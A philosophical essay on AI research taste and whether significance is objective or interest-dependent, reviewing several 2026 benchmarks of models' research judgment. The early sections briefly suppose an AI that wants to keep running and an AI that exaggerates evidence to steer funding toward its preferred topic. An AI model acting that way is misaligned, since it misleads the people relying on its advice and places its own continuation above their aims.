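On the interest-dependent view, significance depends on the interests of some inquirers, who need not be human. The argument that AI could not surpass us adds the assumption that the interests that matter are human. If an AI system had interests, other things could be significant for it. A system that wanted to keep running might rank research on how computer chips wear out above all of medicine. People would rank medicine higher, but each ranking would be right for those who made it, so neither side would have judged better than the other.

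It is unclear whether any current system has interests in this sense. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes AI agents that are instructed to consider whether they have a distinct research taste or just follow trends, such as whatever scores well on a leaderboard. Each agent then considers the tastes of leading researchers, chooses a suitable one and revises its instructions so that it will keep that taste after failed experiments. The agent may then persist with a favorite approach much as a human researcher would, but this doesn't show whether it cares about the approach or is only following instructions.

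If AI systems did have interests, people would find it harder to rely on them for tracing. A system that wanted more research on shells might exaggerate what snails could reveal about the ear, and the charity's specialists might not know enough to catch it. Objectivists would share this worry, since they would see the system's interests as a possible source of bias, like a human expert's.

People would also have to decide whether the system's interests should count when they set research priorities. Heidari and Mohseni take no position on whether science should serve the aims of AI systems, if these systems ever have any. They argue that current systems can't answer to a community as its members do, because nobody can sanction them and they have no reputations to lose. This is a reason not to put them in charge of research, but it doesn't show that their interests wouldn't matter. Babies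 can't answer to a community either, and research on childhood diseases is still significant for them.

### Forecasts that change what people want

One can make an inaccurate prediction accurate by changing either the prediction or the world. Sharadin's *Predicting and Preferring* illustrates the second way with a doctor who uses a model to predict patients' wishes. The model predicts that a patient will prefer radiation, but the patient wants surgery. The doctor suggests that the patient look at gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps, because the patient's answer is lowering the model's accuracy score.

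Predictions can change people's preferences even when nobody intends it. People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. As Sharadin explains, a system that predicts someone will like certain songs will show her more of them, and she may come to like them partly for that reason.

The same could happen with research questions. Suppose an AI system publishes a list of ten topics it predicts will be popular in five years, only three of which would have become popular without the list. Funders set aside money for the listed topics, students choose thesis topics from them, and all ten become popular. Publishing the list has raised the system's accuracy from 30 to 100 percent without improving its judgment. Khosrowi points out that once people act on a system's predictions, its accuracy partly measures its influence. Publishing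 predictions can also lower accuracy, since some researchers may avoid the listed topics to escape competition.

Publishing a random half of the forecasts and sealing the rest could help separate insight from influence. If the published forecasts came true much more often, the difference would be a rough measure of influence. The comparison would still not reveal everything that people had given up to work on the published topics. Khosrowi uses the term "foreclosure" for the risk that worthwhile research people would have done without the system never happens.

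For an objectivist, this kind of influence could make people more or less curious about significant questions, but it couldn't change which questions are significant. On the interest-dependent view, it might. If whatever people are curious about is significant for them, a system that makes them curious about snails makes snails significant for them. The system could then determine what is significant, which had seemed impossible, by changing what people want rather than by judging better than they do.

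Defenders of the interest-dependent view can partly avoid this result by counting only the interests people would have if they were informed. A teacher who asks why the sea rises and falls twice a day also makes students curious, but she does it by showing them something puzzling about the world. The charity staff's new interest in shells would have a similar basis if it arose because the system had explained how snails build them, but not if it arose only because shells kept appearing at the top of their reading lists.

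This distinction will sometimes be hard to apply, because even an adviser that only wants to know what people care about has to ask them. Railton observes that measuring people's preferences, or just getting people to reflect on them, tends to change the answers they give. He thinks this is a reason to be cautious in saying what people's interests are, but not to doubt that they have any.

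## What tests of AI research taste measure

Research taste is the ability to judge which questions, ideas or experiments are worth pursuing. Anyone who tests it has to decide what counts as a right answer. Most tests of AI research taste rely on people's verdicts, even though asking people what they value can change their answers. In 2026 researchers tried citations, journal rankings, later papers, expert opinions and the results of experiments as standards. A system that does well by one of these could do badly by another.

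### Later citations

Tong and colleagues, who treat citations as the mark of good taste, trained their two models in three steps:

1. They took 2.1 million papers from before 2025 and formed 720,341 pairs from the same field and about the same time. One paper in each pair had at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30 percent of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but a pair with 100 and 80 does not.
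2. A language model they call Scientific Judge read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and picked a paper. It earned a reward of 1 if that paper had more citations and 0 if it had fewer. Over many rounds, this made the kinds of reasoning that led to correct picks more likely.
3. A second model, Scientific Thinker, read a paper and proposed several follow-up ideas. Scientific Judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. In a group of five, an idea that beat three of the other four earned 0.75.

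The test used 1,000 new pairs of papers with larger gaps. An answer counted as correct only if the judge picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Training raised the best judge's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 percent, just above the 81.6 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general model. On papers from 2025, after the training period, that judge scored 83.1 percent.

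The judge might have been relying on well-known research groups or popular topics. To check, Tong and colleagues made 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same quarter of the year and the same narrow subject. They made another 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training still raised accuracy on these pairs by 8 to 12 percentage points. A version trained only on computer science also became more accurate in other fields, going from 64.4 to 70.9 percent in physics and from 79.9 to 83.3 percent in mathematics.

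The judge also became better at predicting which papers conference reviewers had scored higher and which had attracted more attention online. It seems to have learned something general about what appeals to people. But a deep paper and a fashionable one can both do well on all three measures, so these results don't show whether the judge detects depth or fashion.

The evidence about the idea generator is weaker. Three other language models compared its ideas with those of its untrained version, but nobody tested whether the ideas worked. The larger generator won 81.5 percent of the time. When Tong and colleagues replaced Scientific Judge with a model that had not been trained on citations, the generator still won 73.0 percent of the time, so much of the improvement did not depend on citations.

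### Journal rankings

Citations take years to accumulate, and they depend partly on where a paper appears and whom its authors know. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, therefore used journals' decisions to publish, which come earlier. With the help of other experts, they sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers of prestige. They then reduced recent articles to short pitches that gave the research question and the theory behind it, but not the methods, results, authors or journal. The task was to identify the journal's tier from the pitch. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

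After training on a few thousand pitches from a field, the best model was right 55.0 percent of the time in public administration and 85.5 percent of the time in psychology. In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 174 junior researchers and 48 journal editors and editorial board members.

| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| 11 leading models without this training, on average | 31.1% |
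| Junior researchers, on average | 31.7% |
| Editors and board members, on average | 36.2% |
| Editors and board members, by majority vote, without ties | 41.6% |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |

A model predicted its field's judgments better than senior members of the field did. The comparison somewhat favors the model, which was trained on 4,479 labeled examples. Only about three experts rated each pitch, so a majority vote could not remove much individual error. A journal's tier reflects many more decisions, and the model could learn what those decisions had in common from thousands of published articles. Similarly, a system could outperform individual scientists by learning to predict the judgment of a large majority of them.

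But a journal's tier is an imperfect sign of a question's importance. Editors and reviewers normally read an article's methods and results before accepting it, so an important question with disappointing data may end up in a minor journal. Standards also change, and a model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 put about 50 percent too many newer articles in the top tier. Gong and colleagues attribute this to growing competition for space in journals, which does not make a question less important.

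### Resemblance to later human work

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the work that researchers later published as their standard. They gave six language models the literature through 2025 in four areas of AI research, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers that people published between January and August 2026.

One test compared ideas in five respects: the kind of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A match counts for more in respects where human papers rarely match. If a fraction p of the human papers match a similar human paper in some respect, that respect has a weight of −log₂ p. For example, if half of the papers matched a similar one in kind of contribution and one in 16 matched in approach, the weights would be 1 and 4.

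The score is the weighted share of the human papers' features that the proposals match. Human papers scored only 11 to 14 percent against one another, and the models averaged 18 percent of that human level. The models did a little better at citing the same literature, at 26 percent of the human level. Writing more proposals helped only slightly, even when there were as many proposals as papers.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models are better at finding the directions people work on than at turning them into concrete approaches. In one area, a model's proposals covered nearly all the broad tasks people worked on. But the closer comparison suggests the models often missed people's questions too. In machine learning systems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals matched the problems of only 1 to 2 percent of the human papers, whereas other human papers matched 28 percent. Part of this gap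 is because each set had only 300 proposals, compared with more than 5,000 papers.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that resemblance to human ideas is a good sign of taste. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched more human ideas than any of the others, but human reviewers rated its proposals lowest.

### Ideas that no human paper shared

A proposal that resembles no human paper might be an opportunity everyone overlooked. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers rate 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers from 0 to 100 without knowing which were which. Half of each group had a match in the other group.

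| Documents | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a matching proposal | 74 | 69 | 50 |
| Proposals with a matching paper | 66 | 54 | 39 |
| Papers with no matching proposal | 76 | 72 | 49 |
| Proposals with no matching paper | 61 | 47 | 38 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. This seems right about the average proposal, as far as reviewers could tell. Reviewers rated the unmatched proposals slightly below the matched ones. If most of the unmatched proposals had been excellent ideas that people had not thought of, their ratings should have been higher than those of the matched ones.

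However, expected success differs from importance, since an ambitious project can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. The two groups of proposals differed by 7 points in expected success but only about 1 point in overall rating. Reviewers also suspected that AI had written 86 percent of the proposals and 39 percent of the papers, which may have affected their scores. The human papers described projects that people had finished and thought worth publishing, while nobody had removed the unsuccessful proposals.

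The results are least informative about opportunities that a whole research community misses, because the reviewers belong to that community. Nägeli would presumably have given Mendel's pea experiments a low score for expected success. An average can also hide a rare exception. If one of the 48 unmatched proposals deserved a rating of 100 instead of 38, correcting its score would raise the group's average by little more than 1 point.

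### Researchers' ratings and choices

One can also ask experienced researchers directly. For their TASTE benchmark, Baig and colleagues had a model write 135 proposals for AI safety research, in groups of three. Four of the ten researchers they recruited scored each group, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

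The benchmark therefore includes only pairs in which a researcher was very confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least 2 points higher than the other on a 1-to-5 scale. Baig and colleagues also limited how often any proposal could appear. On the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers agreed 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the others scored close to chance. Leaving out close calls makes the right answers clearer, but it removes the cases where researchers could most use better judgment.

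Transcripts of the discussions show why researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. In 9 percent, one did not know about relevant earlier work, and in 23 percent they had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. So about half of the disagreements concerned something a person could be wrong about. In another 21 percent, researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and ease of progress. On the interest-dependent view, two people with different weights may both be right about what matters to them, while an objectivist could say that one of them has the weights wrong.

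*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compares models with human researchers without assuming that the researchers are right. Trehan and Chopra described the goals and results of 19 machine learning papers to eight models and offered two possible next steps for each paper. One came from the paper's own recommendations, and the other came from a similar paper. The models saw 80 such pairs in both orders.

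Eight models chose between the authors' direction and an alternative in 80 pairs, each shown in both orders. Depending on the model, they chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0 to 67.5 percent of pairs and the alternative both times in 15.0 to 36.2 percent. In the rest, their choice changed with the order. On 24 pairs, at least four models chose the alternative both times. In a small pilot study, ten people chose the authors' direction in 61 percent of their answers, so human outsiders often disagreed with the authors too.

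Some of the models' apparent preferences may be failed predictions. A model that consistently picks the alternative might have its own taste, but the models kept most of these choices even when Trehan and Chopra asked them to predict what the authors would choose.

Other researchers have tested whether models can recognize a sound plan. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from conference submissions and labeled them with reviewers' soundness scores. Zhong and colleagues report that models tended to rate unsound ideas as sound. This is a serious weakness in a research adviser, but correcting it would not be enough to give the adviser good taste, because a sound plan could still be trivial, such as a plan to count the e's in a library.

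### The results of experiments

One can test which research is promising by carrying it out instead of asking people. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose small follow-up experiments, five at a time. Before any experiment ran, each model predicted whether the result would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked each set of five by how worthwhile the experiments were. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, whose results researchers would never see if they ran only their favorites.

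AI judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models were less successful at choosing among their own ideas. In 38 percent of cases, a model's first choice was the experiment the judges valued most, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But the experiment a model wrote down first did about as well, so there is little evidence that ranking helped. No human researchers took part, so the study does not show whether people would have chosen better.

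Whether an experiment passed depended partly on how a model had set up the test. Four of the experiments tested whether a language model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three AI reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis, but three experiments passed because they required a difference of 5 percentage points, and the fourth failed because it required 8.

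Jaffe and Sherburn used task scores as their standard, which requires no opinion about the proposals. Their test, TasteVal, consists of eight AI research tasks, each with a score to improve, in areas such as selecting training data and training language models. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. Human experts worked with the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill should matter little. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

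The main measure is how much computing time a researcher needs to reach a given score:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.30 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so by this measure it designed experiments better than the experts did. Its attempts cost about one-thirtieth as much as the human attempts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

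Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the AI submissions for novelty. Most adapted or combined known methods, and none contained an essential component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions contained one either, so the result may not reflect a limit specific to AI.

Most scientists work without a score that measures how well they are doing. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and feedback on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The human experts had worked only on the original version, so we also don't know how much they would have struggled without a score.

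### What a high score could show

Suppose researchers choose between the proposals in 100 pairs and pick the better one 80 times. A model that always recognized the better proposal would agree with them 80 times, while a model that copied their preferences, including their mistakes, would agree 100 times. So a test that rewards agreement with people cannot by itself show that a model has better judgment than they do. A model that scored above the human mark of 77 percent on TASTE would have predicted certain researchers' preferences better than their colleagues could, but this would not show that those preferences were correct.

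Researchers' ratings of a proposal can be wrong even if significance depends on human interests. The ratings partly express what the researchers care about, but they also reflect estimates of whether the proposal will work and what it will lead to. The disagreements on TASTE show that these estimates are often wrong.

A test can show that a model forecasts people's later verdicts better than today's experts do. For example, a model could predict more accurately than editors which 2026 papers researchers will cite most by 2046. The management test was similar, except that the journals had already made their decisions. But the research community's later verdict might also be mistaken, as it was when phrenology became popular.

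Experimental results come closest to an independent standard, because a method can raise a score even if every expert expected it to fail. But someone still has to choose what the score measures. Jaffe and Sherburn could add a ninth task, predicting the number of e's in each book in a library. A model that matched the best expert's accuracy in half the computing time would get a multiplier of 2, the same as it would for doing so on an important task. TasteVal is good evidence that models can work out which research would serve a given goal, but not that they can tell which goals are worth having.

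All of these results are consistent with both views of significance. An objectivist can say that the best models are learning to detect depth, while someone who thinks significance depends on human interests can say that they are learning what people want and how to get it.

### A test that could tell the two views apart

Two existing suggestions would be useful in a better test. A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post about an earlier test based on citations, suggests using models whose training ended before a discovery. One could ask such a model how to defeat DiffPure, a method for protecting AI systems from attack, and compare its answer with DiffAttack, a method that later succeeded. People who did not know the outcome could answer the same question. Kanke suggests giving an agent and human researchers the same fixed budget to divide among their own experiments.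 This would make ranking experiments more like real research, because money spent on one experiment is not available for another.

These tests would measure how well a model chooses once it has a goal. To compare the two views of significance, researchers would also have to vary the goal:

1. Train several systems on the same observations of nature, leaving out citations, prizes and other signs of what people value.
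2. Reward each system for something different, such as keeping plants alive, forecasting storms or designing light bridges.
3. Give every system the same list of unanswered questions, including many whose answers would not help any of them earn a reward, and let each divide a research budget among them.
4. Investigate all the questions, including those that no system chose, and measure how much the answers explain.

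Questions with no practical use matter most for testing whether significance is objective. If significance depends on interests, AI systems with different goals have no reason to agree on which of these questions are significant. If it depends on features such as explanatory depth, capable systems might come to favor the same ones. Suppose each system picks 20 questions from a list of 200 that have no practical use. Two systems picking at random would share 2 on average. If they shared 12, and the answers to those 12 explained far more than the answers to the others, objectivists would have some of the evidence they need.

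The test would be very hard to run. People would have to write the list of questions, so it would already reflect human interests. The systems might also ignore the useless questions, since exploring them would earn no reward. Developers could reward the systems for finding simple patterns or deep explanations, but then any agreement would only show that the reward had worked.

Even without such a reward, the systems might learn to look for deep explanations because these help with plants, storms and bridges. They might then apply the habit to questions where it has no use, as Grimm suggests people did with eclipses. In that case, their agreement would still come from similar needs. Researchers could try to prevent this by making the systems' goals less alike, but systems with almost nothing in common might not be able to work on the same questions.

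Measuring how much the answers explain would also be hard, because the available measures conflict. Researchers would have to choose how to weight them or consider only the comparisons on which every measure agrees. They might also have to wait a long time, since biologists needed more than thirty years to see what Mendel's results could explain.

As with the imagined aliens and trees, an objectivist could attribute disagreement to error, and someone who thinks significance depends on interests could attribute agreement to shared curiosity. The test could make one view much less plausible than the other, but it could not show that a system with no curiosity about the deepest questions would have any reason to pursue them.
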